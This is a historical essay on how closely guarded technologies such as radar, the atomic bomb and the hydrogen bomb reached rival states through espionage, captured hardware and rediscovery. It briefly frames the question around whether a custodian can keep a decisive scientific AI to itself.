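# How quickly guarded strategic technologies have spread to rival states

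## What counts as a guarded technology, and how to measure its spread

A guarded technology is a capability whose holder takes deliberate steps, such as secrecy or export bans, to keep rivals from having it. The atomic bomb is the standard case, and others include stealth aircraft, jet engines, ciphers and the machines that print advanced computer chips. Some of these reached rival states within a few years, while others stayed with one or two holders for decades. The reasons include spying, the capture of an aircraft, and factory skills that nobody managed to write down. For each technology, the questions are how long the first holder had it alone, what ended that monopoly, and why it lasted as long as it did.

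The historical record also offers a way to test the claim that no custodian can keep a decisive scientific AI to itself. A custodian is the body that holds a powerful AI system and decides who may use it. A scientific AI is a system that answers scientific questions and predicts outcomes, whether or not it acts on its own. It would be decisive if sole possession let its holder prevail over everyone else.

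### Rivals, lags and channels

A rival is any state, even an ally, that the holder intends to exclude from the technology. For example, the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended nuclear collaboration with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The lag is the time between the first holder reaching a stated milestone and a rival reaching it. A channel is the route by which a rival gets the technology. *Double or Nothing?* (Montgomery, 2020), a paper on the spread of technologies with both civilian and military uses, sorts channels into buying, begging, stealing and copying. A finer division into six separates some routes that these four categories combine.

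- Espionage: in June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch and a detailed description of the bomb that would devastate Nagasaki.
- Independent rediscovery, in which a rival works the technology out without decisive information from the first holder: Britain and Germany each developed radar in the 1930s, largely unaware of the other's progress.
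- Captured hardware: Soviet engineers reproduced the American B-29 bomber from aircraft that had made emergency landings on Soviet territory in 1944.
- Deliberate transfer: in the 1950s the Soviet Union supplied China with a nuclear reactor and with design data for a uranium-separation plant.
- Movement of people: British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos went home and compiled a bomb manual from memory.
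- Open publication: in 1945 the US government itself released the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made the bomb.

A rival can also gain just from learning that something works, which is called the demonstration effect. Many in France thought an atomic bomb too ambitious for any country but a superpower until Britain tested one in October 1952, and in 1954 the French government committed itself to building its own. Chokepoints are scarce inputs, such as enriched uranium or advanced chips, that a rival must have before it can use the knowledge it has.

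Montgomery argues that judging how much a leak mattered requires comparing what happened with a plausible account of what the rival would have done unaided. China had planned a plutonium bomb before Soviet assistance turned its programme towards enriched uranium, and on one analysis it could have tested a plutonium bomb at around the same time without Soviet help. If that is right, a large and well-documented transfer saved China almost no time. Because nobody can observe what the rival would have done unaided, estimates of the years a spy or a donor saved should have wide margins of error.

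### Which milestone

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, a lag of four years and a month. But a country that has tested a device may not yet have a weapon its air force can deliver, let alone an arsenal. In 1960 the Soviet Union had 354 strategic warheads and the United States had 3,127, according to *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow 2017). If the milestone is equal forces, the American lead was still large fifteen years after Hiroshima.

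A rival may also cancel an advantage by finding a countermeasure, without acquiring the technology. So there are at least four possible endpoints to measure to (first test, first usable weapon, equal performance, effective countermeasure), and they can be decades apart. Which one to use depends on what the lead was for. If a monopoly is meant to let a country make threats without fear of retaliation, a few deliverable bombs in a rival's hands may be enough to end it. Brow reasons roughly this way about the atomic bomb. He asks how many warheads a country needs to avoid being at a disadvantage, and he dates the end of the American advantage to 1949.

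Brow, a US Air Force intelligence officer, wrote his study as a thesis at Air University. The Pentagon was then planning to spend at least $18 billion over five years on a new round of military technology, and he wanted to know how long the advantage from such technology lasts. He compared early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft, using a different kind of event to date the end of each advantage.

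| Technology | Length of advantage, according to Brow | What ends it | What another milestone would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar (Britain over Germany) | About nine months in 1940 | Germany turns its own radars into an effective warning system | On quality of equipment, Britain had no lead |
| Atomic weapons (United States over Soviet Union) | 1945 to 1949 | First Soviet test | On size of arsenal, a large American lead in 1960 |
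| Stealth aircraft (United States over everyone) | Mid-1980s to 2002 | Chinese and Russian defences that keep US forces at a distance | On a rival's own aircraft, Russia had none in service by 2017 |

The stealth date is the least certain. Brow considers March 1999, when Serbian forces shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft, but dismisses it as one badly planned mission. He chooses 2002 because an American think tank published its first papers on the new Chinese and Russian defences that year. The problem may have become serious at a different time from when Washington analysts began writing about it. The three durations are useful as separate estimates, but they don't show that the advantage from stealth lasted four times as long as the advantage from the bomb, because each is measured to a different kind of endpoint.

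### Radar, and what it takes to adopt a technology

The choice of milestone matters most for radar. The German physicist Heinrich Hertz showed in the 1880s that objects reflect radio waves, and the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a ship-detecting device in 1904. By the late 1930s, German sets worked on wavelengths as short as 50 centimetres and were more accurate than anything in Britain, where the Chain Home stations used a crude 12-metre wave. But Britain had a purpose for radar, to prevent a repeat of the First World War bombing of London, and a system for using it. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding's Fighter Command fed radar reports into a central organisation that sent fighters up only when raiders were on the way, while German units mostly relied on whatever radar they had nearby.

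British secrecy and German assumptions both helped protect Britain's advantage in radar. In the summer of 1939 a Zeppelin flew along the British coast to listen for radar, and Brow gives two accounts of why it failed. In one, the receivers were tuned to short wavelengths and missed the Chain Home radar network. In the other, the Germans picked up its 12-metre signal, but their signals chief, Wolfgang Martini, could not believe that anyone would use that wavelength for radar. In July 1940 the Luftwaffe's main intelligence survey of British air power omitted the network. Brow says Britain had an advantage throughout the Battle of Britain, which he puts at about nine months. Most British accounts date the battle from July to October, so his figure looks generous. He also calls the advantage more strategic than technological, which is hard to dispute on his evidence.

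Brow explains such results with a theory from the political scientist Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz argues that the adoption of a military innovation depends on financial intensity, meaning the money and other resources it takes, and organisational capital, meaning an armed force's capacity to change its habits and structure. Rivals adopt an innovation quickly when these requirements are low, but may look for another way to restore the balance when they are high. The theory implies that a stolen blueprint is useful to a state only as far as its budget and institutions allow. Nuclear weapons are costly but require comparatively little organisational change, since a state can run them outside the normal chain of command. Radar as Britain used it cost about as much as a battleship by the end of 1940, which either country could afford, but rebuilding air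 defence around it was harder.

Brow's comparison uses four variables: political context, scientific and industrial capacity (including resources), security, and systemic integration, meaning how well a state fits the device into its forces and strategy. He ranks integration first and an unstable political setting second. He ranks capacity lower because he treats it as a precondition, and security lower because he judges that it gains only slightly more time.

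Some of this fits his cases badly. He measures capacity with an index of each state's share of world population, steel, energy, soldiers and the like, and concludes that a state with a much lower score will always lose the technological edge. But Britain, which he credits with the advantage, scored 0.094 in 1940 to Germany's 0.171. He also says that secrecy guaranteed the American lead in stealth until the Gulf War of 1991, which is much more than a slight extension. Three cases are too few to rank four variables reliably. His observation about integration is the most useful part, because it explains how a state can possess a technology for years and get little from it.

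### Tacit knowledge

A rival state with money, a willing army and a full set of drawings may still struggle to build a guarded technology. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists of technology at the University of Edinburgh, made this argument about nuclear weapons in a 1995 article that also appears as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy and send, from tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice that drawings and documents do not convey. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which children do not learn from written instructions.

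Nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to the common view, if making a bomb depends on tacit skill that passes only from person to person. If nobody passed the skill on for perhaps two generations, it could be lost, and a later builder would have to go through something like the original invention again. The same reasoning applies to a rival who has the documents but has never met the people with the skill.

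Mackenzie and Spinardi offer three bodies of evidence, the first from Los Alamos. The laboratory opened in 1943 with the idea of the bomb and much of the relevant physics already in place. Their newspaper summary of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner even advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join because the work would be too easy. But the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

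They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs were approximations and that a good design took judgement, which they had acquired by working with older colleagues and through tests. The designers had some reason to stress the limits of computers, because a permanent ban on testing was in prospect. Still, the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, which suggests that the files did not contain all the necessary knowledge.

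As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every atomic bomb programme after the American one took longer. Soviet designers set out to copy the American bomb from Fuchs's description and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain took five years to make its copy, even with people who had been at Los Alamos. In 1944 British planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people; by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Pakistan, according to US officials, received a complete and proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

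The timings are weaker evidence than they seem. Much of the Soviet effort went into creating a plutonium industry in a country that the war had wrecked, and Britain was short of fissile material and of skilled staff whom other departments would release. A programme rich in tacit skill would have met these chokepoints too. Mackenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that the first tests of all the overseas programmes seem to have worked. If the skill were as local as the strong version of their thesis implies, we would expect some to have failed. They concede that a newcomer can draw on skills from civilian nuclear power, and that someone prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

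The Nth Country Experiment, a secret American project at the Livermore weapons laboratory, tested whether outsiders could design a nuclear weapon from unclassified material. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory gave the task to three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons, who produced a design on paper. Nobody had to cast, machine or assemble anything, so the exercise shows only that capable outsiders could recover the explicit part of the knowledge. With Fuchs's papers and the Smyth Report, the Soviet team was confident enough to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had, but it still had to repeat most of the experiments and learn the manufacturing for itself.

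### Secrets that did not spread

Skill of this kind can be lost when the people who have it die. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. An older example is Greek fire, the burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at enemy fleets from the late seventh century. The emperors restricted the recipe and the apparatus to very few people. The chronicler Theophanes relates that the Bulgars captured 36 of the spraying tubes and a stock of the liquid in 812, but there is no record that they used them. Arab forces had incendiaries of their own, but no rival is known to have reproduced the whole Byzantine weapon, so the lag has no end date. The Byzantines themselves eventually lost the ability to make it, and historians still disagree about what was in the liquid.

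Secrets that were kept are easy to leave out of a count. Leaks produce spy trials and defectors' memoirs, and instruments around the world detect a rival's first test. A secret that was kept may leave no public account, and one that is still being kept cannot appear on any list. This selection bias makes guarded technologies seem to leak more than they do. The opposite error is also possible, since some technologies stay exclusive because rivals do not much want them. Brow thinks the Soviet Union had the science and industry for stealth aircraft but chose to spend on air defence, so part of the long American lead may have little to do with how well the United States kept its secrets.

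Larger samples do not remove the difficulty. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid 2017) used patents from organisations that serve the defence sector and found no statistically significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies diffuse, contrary to the prevailing view that military ones spread less. But the study tracked the spread of inventions into later inventions, rather than into rival states. Published patents are also open to anyone, so the technologies that governments guard most closely are the least likely to be in the data.

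## The atomic bomb: four years, with help from spies

In a secret test code-named Trinity, the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks (1,505 days) later. The Soviet bomb followed the design of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet intelligence had obtained from people inside the American project. This is why the bomb is the standard example of a guarded technology lost to spies. It is less clear how much longer the American monopoly would have lasted without the spying.

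### Uranium and plutonium

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split and release energy in a chain reaction. The two kinds that mattered in the 1940s were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate it. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but a nuclear reactor can make it from the common form of uranium, and chemists can then extract it. Producing either material requires a large new industry. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts uranium separation alone at about 60 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, which at its peak employed about one in every thousand Americans. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, took roughly 4 per cent of the budget.

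Both routes begin with uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the West to control the world's high-grade ore, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the supply, according to Ord. Groves had American aircraft bomb a plant near Berlin that made uranium metal. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to pass into the Soviet occupation zone. The historian David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), said in an Atomic Heritage Foundation interview (2018) that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from.

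The Soviet Union found enough uranium within a few years, because the metal is common in poorer ores that a determined state can mine. In 1946 Soviet prospectors located large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in the Soviet zone of Germany. According to official figures for 1951 that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in eastern Europe, and over 100,000 more were prospecting and mining at home, so roughly half the workforce was working to overcome the shortage of ore.

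Captured uranium also helped. In 1945 a Soviet search party found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt, and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, estimated that this saved a year on his first experimental reactor. During the war, Kurchatov had also tried to order uranium from Washington through the Lend-Lease aid programme. Groves feared that a refusal would reveal American interest in the metal, so he sent a small consignment. The uranium helped Kurchatov's experiments, and the deception achieved nothing because Stalin already knew about the American project. The historian Ethan Pollock retells the episode in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Michael Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009).

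### Four years of reports and two weeks of action

Soviet intelligence had known about the bomb since the autumn of 1941. John Cairncross, secretary to a British minister, passed on the Maud Report, in which a committee of British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Moscow did nothing with it at first. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report to mislead him.

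The physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme. Stalin ordered one that September, but it was still small in May 1945, when Beria and Kurchatov were asking for about 400 more people, including support staff, for Kurchatov's laboratory. Even after Klaus Fuchs's detailed description of the plutonium bomb arrived in June, Stalin did not make the project urgent.

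On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned the research into a crash programme, and he later told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. This is a strong example of the demonstration effect. It also limits what anyone can attribute to espionage, because the Soviet Union would have learned about Hiroshima from the newspapers even without spies.

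### What the spies passed on

The Soviet civilian intelligence service that later became the KGB and the military intelligence service, the GRU, both ran agents in the project. *Spies* (2009), by the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr and the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev, estimates that the Soviets obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies. The table covers six of the main ones.

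| Spy | Position | What he passed on | How the public learned of him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior physicist in the British team, in New York and then Los Alamos | Work on uranium separation, the behaviour of plutonium, a description of the plutonium bomb | Confessed in January 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | A second account of the plutonium bomb, methods of uranium separation | Washington released decoded Soviet cables in 1995 |
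| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | A workshop view of the same bomb and a sample of one component | Confessed in June 1950 |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Data on a Canadian reactor and a minute sample of uranium-235 | A Soviet cipher clerk defected in Ottawa in 1945 |
| George Koval | Army technician in radiation safety, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and in Ohio | Information from the plants where he worked, with few details public | A Russian book in 2002 and an award from Vladimir Putin in 2007 |
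| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Something about the bomb, but nobody outside the archives knows what | Two historians named him in 2019 |

Fuchs was the most important of the spies. Soviet physicists had no plutonium of their own to measure, and his reports included a property of the material that ruled out the simpler of the two American designs for a plutonium bomb. He also passed on early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes calls the three Los Alamos sources then known an ideal combination. They were a senior theorist, a junior physicist and a machinist, so Moscow could check each one's account of the weapon against the others.

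Some of the espionage concerned uranium production rather than the bomb itself. Russell McNutt, a civil engineer at the firm that designed the large uranium-separation plant at Oak Ridge, supplied plans of the facility. His handlers wanted him to move to Tennessee, but he refused because he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York.

Koval and Seborer are much harder to assess. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* relays the view that Koval may have done more for the Soviet bomb than anyone except Fuchs. But Haynes notes that very little has emerged from the GRU's archives, so outsiders cannot test the claim. The evidence on Seborer conflicts. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, found that his contact, a New York lawyer, told an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". In a 1947 message, however, the KGB described his group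 as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have reported earlier to the GRU, which would reconcile the two accounts, but their evidence is circumstantial.

The list of known spies is probably incomplete. Hall's name became public fifty years after his spying and Seborer's more than seventy, and the decoded cables contain cover names that nobody has matched to a person. Some earlier accounts also included too many spies. KGB memoirs of the early 1990s described another Los Alamos spy, Perseus, whom Soviet and Russian intelligence had invented to protect Hall. FAS (1994) wrote of perhaps ten scientists still unknown, but researchers have not found that many.

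Most of these people acted out of conviction. Fuchs had joined the German Communists as a student after deciding that the Social Democrats could not stop Hitler. He later accepted money from the KGB, which he said he did to prove his loyalty. Hall went looking for a Soviet contact in New York at nineteen. Both in 1944 and half a century later, he justified his spying by the balance of power between states. Greenglass shared his beliefs with his family. His sister Ethel and her husband Julius Rosenberg, who ran a Soviet spy network, recruited Greenglass's wife, and she recruited him. Koval, by contrast, was an American whom the GRU had trained in Moscow and sent home as an agent. The US Army then drafted him and happened to assign him to the Manhattan Project.

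### Why counterintelligence missed them

American security officers were mainly looking for German spies, because the United States was at war with Germany and Germany had its own atomic project. Haynes told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, ranked fourth among American counterintelligence targets, behind Germany, Japan and Italy. Groves also made it a priority to keep the project's cost from Congress. He later testified that his security system had aimed mainly at leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. He also could not be very selective about scientists, because many of the best were sympathetic to the Soviet Union.

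The agencies also worked against each other. The army did not tell the FBI that the Manhattan Project existed, and the bureau took a couple of years to find out. When the chemist Martin Kamen met a Soviet intelligence officer for lunch in San Francisco, an army surveillance team and an FBI team collided in the restaurant doorway.

American counterintelligence did catch some people. The FBI saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, meeting a known GRU officer, and the army called him up from the reserves and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, offered his notes to a Communist organiser whose house the FBI had bugged. Both men lost their access without a trial, which is usually what counterintelligence officers want. But in both cases the FBI was already watching the person they met. A spy was much safer if his courier had attracted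 no attention, as Fuchs's apparently had not during the war.

### The Smyth Report

The Soviet Union could buy some of the information it needed in bookshops. On 12 August 1945, before Japan had surrendered, the US government released an account of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The report revealed the size of the effort, the main methods of producing fissile material, and by implication the methods that had not worked, but it left out how to build the weapon. The physicist Leo Szilard objected that it "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". Gordin found that Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve, and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers they drafted into the work.

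Its supporters thought that citizens of a democracy should know about a weapon of this kind, and that Soviet scientists would soon learn most of the contents anyway. They also thought it would help security. Reporters were already questioning the project's tens of thousands of workers, who would know from an official account what they could and could not discuss. James Conant, one of the government's senior science advisers, pressed for release. The British were uneasy but gave way.

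Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. Yet neither side knew about Fuchs or Hall in 1945, and the report was more useful to Moscow because the spies could fill its deliberate gaps. Barton Bernstein, another contributor to the symposium of Schweber and colleagues, thinks it is still unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb. Part of its effect would be hard to separate from that of espionage. Kurchatov could give the published book to his staff, most of whom he could not show the stolen papers.

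### How much time the spies saved

Writers commonly credit Holloway with the estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, or two to three. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) summarises his book as saying that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. That is between sixteen months and three years and four months after the first Soviet test in August 1949, a range that includes all of the two-to-three-year estimate and most of the one-to-two-year estimate. The estimate is an expert's judgement rather than a calculation, and in his 2018 interview Holloway said only that Soviet physicists would have gone "more slowly", without giving a number.

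Haynes goes further, arguing that Soviet engineers learned through espionage which of the Americans' many dead ends to avoid, and so built their bomb with a fraction of the time, money and manpower of the Manhattan Project. If he means that the Soviet project was faster than the American one, he is wrong, because each took about four years. The manpower claim also looks doubtful given Holloway's figure of 600,000 people for the Soviet project, although that count dates from 1951 and includes many miners. Haynes may still be right that the Soviet project would have been slower and more expensive without spies.

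Gordin asks whether the spies saved any time. Beria never fully trusted their material, and the scientists had reason to think that their lives depended on the first test. In a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had helped start the British bomb project, repeats its finding that Yulii Khariton, the chief bomb designer, and his colleagues "had to check everything for themselves". Separate teams, some with German specialists, repeated work to check the stolen results. So much checking may have taken as long as doing the research from scratch. Gordin grants that the intelligence "surely saved much uncertainty", and he does not claim that it saved no time. In his reply to Schweber and colleagues, he says he avoids reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

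Checking an answer is normally quicker than finding one, which counts against Gordin's argument. But the Soviet test had to wait for the slowest part of the project, which was probably producing the plutonium. Khariton's laboratory opened in the spring of 1946. The reactor that made the plutonium did not start until June 1948, and problems later forced its operators to shut it down for a time. The Soviet designers therefore had more than three years before the test, while Los Alamos had done the same job in a little over two. If the Soviet designers could have kept anywhere near the American pace unaided, the stolen design saved them work and worry but did not bring the test forward.

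The United States started its first reactor in December 1942. The Soviet Union started its own in December 1946, already four years behind. The Americans then took two years and seven months to reach their first bomb test, and the Soviet team took two years and eight months. The Soviet Union therefore did not catch up during the stage when a stolen bomb design should have helped most. The comparison is rough, because the Soviet Union had just lost some 27 million people and much of its industry in the war.

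The best argument that espionage saved the Soviet Union time is that it supplied a design for a plutonium bomb. Poor ore and troublesome separation plants meant that the country had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, about six years after the United States, despite all the reports on how the Americans had made theirs. Plutonium was available sooner, but a plutonium bomb is harder to design. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Khariton and Kurchatov would have built the simpler uranium bomb first if they had had the material. Without the spies' design, they might have got stuck on plutonium and had to wait for uranium until 1951, the early end of Holloway's estimate. Western control of ore would then have delayed the bomb by two years. FAS also reported estimates of about two years.

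Internal Soviet schedules could settle much of this. A finished and tested bomb design waiting for plutonium would suggest that Gordin's suspicion was right about the design. Holloway's view would look right if the schedules showed Kurchatov cancelling experiments or dropping lines of reactor research after reading intelligence. Some evidence supports Holloway. In a wartime memorandum, Kurchatov wrote that espionage had let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem. But he wrote this before the years of checking, and to the official responsible for the project.

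Participants' memoirs are a poor guide to how much the Soviet project owed to espionage. Kurchatov presented stolen results as his own suggestions, and colleagues admired his intuition, so many of them did not know that the results came from spies. Those who did know had reputations to defend. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) describes a bitter quarrel in Russia between scientists and intelligence veterans over who deserved the credit. The Russian atomic energy ministry has since published several large volumes of documents, with some material removed for secrecy.

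On present evidence, spying seems more likely to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years than no time at all, and a saving of more than three years would be surprising. Even a short saving could have mattered, because the Korean War began in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test, and Haynes says that Stalin cited his new bomb among the reasons for approving the North Korean attack.

### An experiment in rediscovery

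The Nth Country Experiment bears on the same dispute. From 1964 to 1967, young physicists at Livermore designed a bomb on paper using unclassified material. When they wanted an experiment, they described it in writing, and laboratory specialists worked out what would have happened and sent back the result. The design took about three person-years of work, and the laboratory judged that a device built to it would have exploded with considerable force.

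A handful of beginners had designed a bomb in under three years, while a Soviet laboratory full of experienced physicists had more than three years to do the same. This supports the view that the design was not what held the Soviet Union back. But the beginners had advantages. By 1964 governments had declassified much of nuclear physics, computers had improved, and everyone had known for nineteen years that such a bomb was possible. The beginners also worked only on paper, so they didn't need fissile material, which had been the expensive part for both the United States and the Soviet Union.

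### American forecasts

After Hiroshima, officials in Washington were obsessed with how long the monopoly would last, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* Between September and November 1945, Groves suggested ten years, then five to twenty, then fifteen to twenty, and finally twenty. Gordin found that estimates across the government ranged from two years to forty, or never. By 1949, most fell between five and ten. He attributes the narrowing to the passage of time, since no better information had arrived.

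The Central Intelligence Agency's forecast was four years too late, closer than Groves's final figure, which was too long by about sixteen. In July 1948 the agency named mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. It gave the same dates in July 1949, less than two months before the test, and was still circulating a forecast of this kind in September, weeks after it. (Gordin gives the earliest date in the September forecast as 1951.)

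Forecasters mostly reasoned from their own experience. Groves had managed a huge engineering project, so he thought engineering and ore would hold the Russians back and gave little weight to their physicists. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, had met several of those physicists in the 1930s and rated them higher. Decades later, Harold Agnew, who also became director of Los Alamos, recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Harold Agnew* that the Soviet test came only a little sooner than he and his colleagues had expected. But David Lilienthal, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1949, wrote in his journal at the time that official claims to have expected it were "bunk".

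According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues that American atomic intelligence succeeded against Germany because Groves controlled all of it, and failed against the Soviet Union because nobody had that control. But the targets also differed. Stalin's police state was almost closed to foreign agents, and no reorganisation in Washington would have changed that. The United States instead detected the Soviet test with aircraft that carried filters to collect radioactive dust. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up traces of the explosion, and Truman announced it on 23 September. Without those flights, Holloway notes, the test might have stayed secret, and historians might now date the end of the American monopoly later than 1949.

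### Why the United States did not stop its rival

The United States tried diplomacy first. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer supplying many of the ideas, proposed an international authority to control uranium and the dangerous stages of atomic work. The committee relied on controlling materials because it did not believe the secrets would keep. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations that June. It added punishments for violators that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet delegation wanted to ban and destroy the weapons first. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

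The order of the steps was the main difficulty. Bernstein points out that the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors first and trust the Americans to share their knowledge later. If Washington had backed out halfway, it would have kept its monopoly and gained a survey of Soviet industry. Peierls, following Holloway, reports that Stalin saw the plan as a way to make the monopoly permanent and would have refused it even without the clause on vetoes. Pollock agrees that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the offer, and Gordin was inclined to think so too. If they are right, better drafting would not have prolonged the monopoly, except perhaps by persuading Stalin to delay.

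The remaining option was force, and some prominent Americans recommended attacking the Soviet Union before it could arm. Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that officers and officials discussed the idea more seriously than earlier historians had realised, especially once the American lead began to shrink. Truman rejected the idea. When his navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace in August 1950, the administration disowned the speech. The air force suspended the head of its Air War College for similar remarks, and Truman said in a broadcast to the country that he did not believe in preventive war.

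Scholars disagree about why Truman did not start a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Scott Silverstone argues in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) that American leaders never seriously considered it because they thought it wrong for a democracy to start such a war. In *Nuclear Politics* (2017), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro instead emphasize that the Soviet army was strong enough to make any war long and terrible, whatever happened to Soviet cities.

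The military evidence supports Debs and Monteiro on the years of the monopoly. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948, according to Carnegie Quarterly, and Fuchs had told Moscow how few there were. American planners expected a long war in Europe in which the bomb would be useful but not decisive. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself bring surrender. Forecasts that the monopoly would last until 1953 also gave the president little reason to go to war to preserve it in 1948.

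Besides cost, Truman's unease about the bomb itself helps explain his restraint. During the Berlin crisis of 1948 he refused to endorse plans for using it, to the dismay of his defence secretary. By 1952 the United States had about 830 bombs, far more than the Soviet Union, and he still did not attack. But by then a war would also have meant Soviet atomic bombs falling on American allies, so his restraint in those years does not show what he would have done with 830 bombs and no nuclear rival.

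## The hydrogen bomb: leaked, inferred or reinvented

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 pushed the United States towards a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse, the reaction that powers the Sun. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on it to continue, although nobody yet knew how to build one. Early in 1951 the physicists Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a workable method at Los Alamos. The United States tested it on a Pacific atoll on 1 November 1952. The test, called Mike, released the energy of more than 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), about 500 times that of the Nagasaki bomb.

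The Teller–Ulam design has two separate stages, and the first sets off the second. Four countries besides the United States had tested two-stage bombs by the end of 1968.

| Country | First atomic test | Two-stage test | Time between them | Lag behind the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7 years 4 months | |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3 years 1 month |
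| Britain | October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | 14 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | 15 years 10 months |

### Nine months or thirty-seven

On 8 August 1953 the Soviet premier, Georgi Malenkov, declared that the United States had no monopoly of the hydrogen bomb. Four days later Soviet scientists exploded a 400-kiloton device in Kazakhstan, about twenty times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. If that device counts as a hydrogen bomb, the American lead lasted about nine months. If the measure is the first Soviet two-stage bomb, the counterpart of the American Mike device, the lead lasted about 37 months, until November 1955. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, insisted on the longer figure in *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin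 of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) because people were still giving the interval as barely ten months.

The 1953 device, which its designers called the Sloika after a Russian pastry, got about 80 per cent of its energy from ordinary fission. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) points out that Mike had the same proportion, so the fission share does not distinguish the two designs. The Sloika's more important limitation was that its yield could not be increased much. By mid-1954 its designers had found that it would be difficult to get more than a megaton from a version small enough for their aircraft without very costly materials, whereas a two-stage bomb has almost no upper limit. The 1955 bomb fitted into the same casing as the Sloika and released 1.6 megatons, although its makers had deliberately halved its yield for the test.

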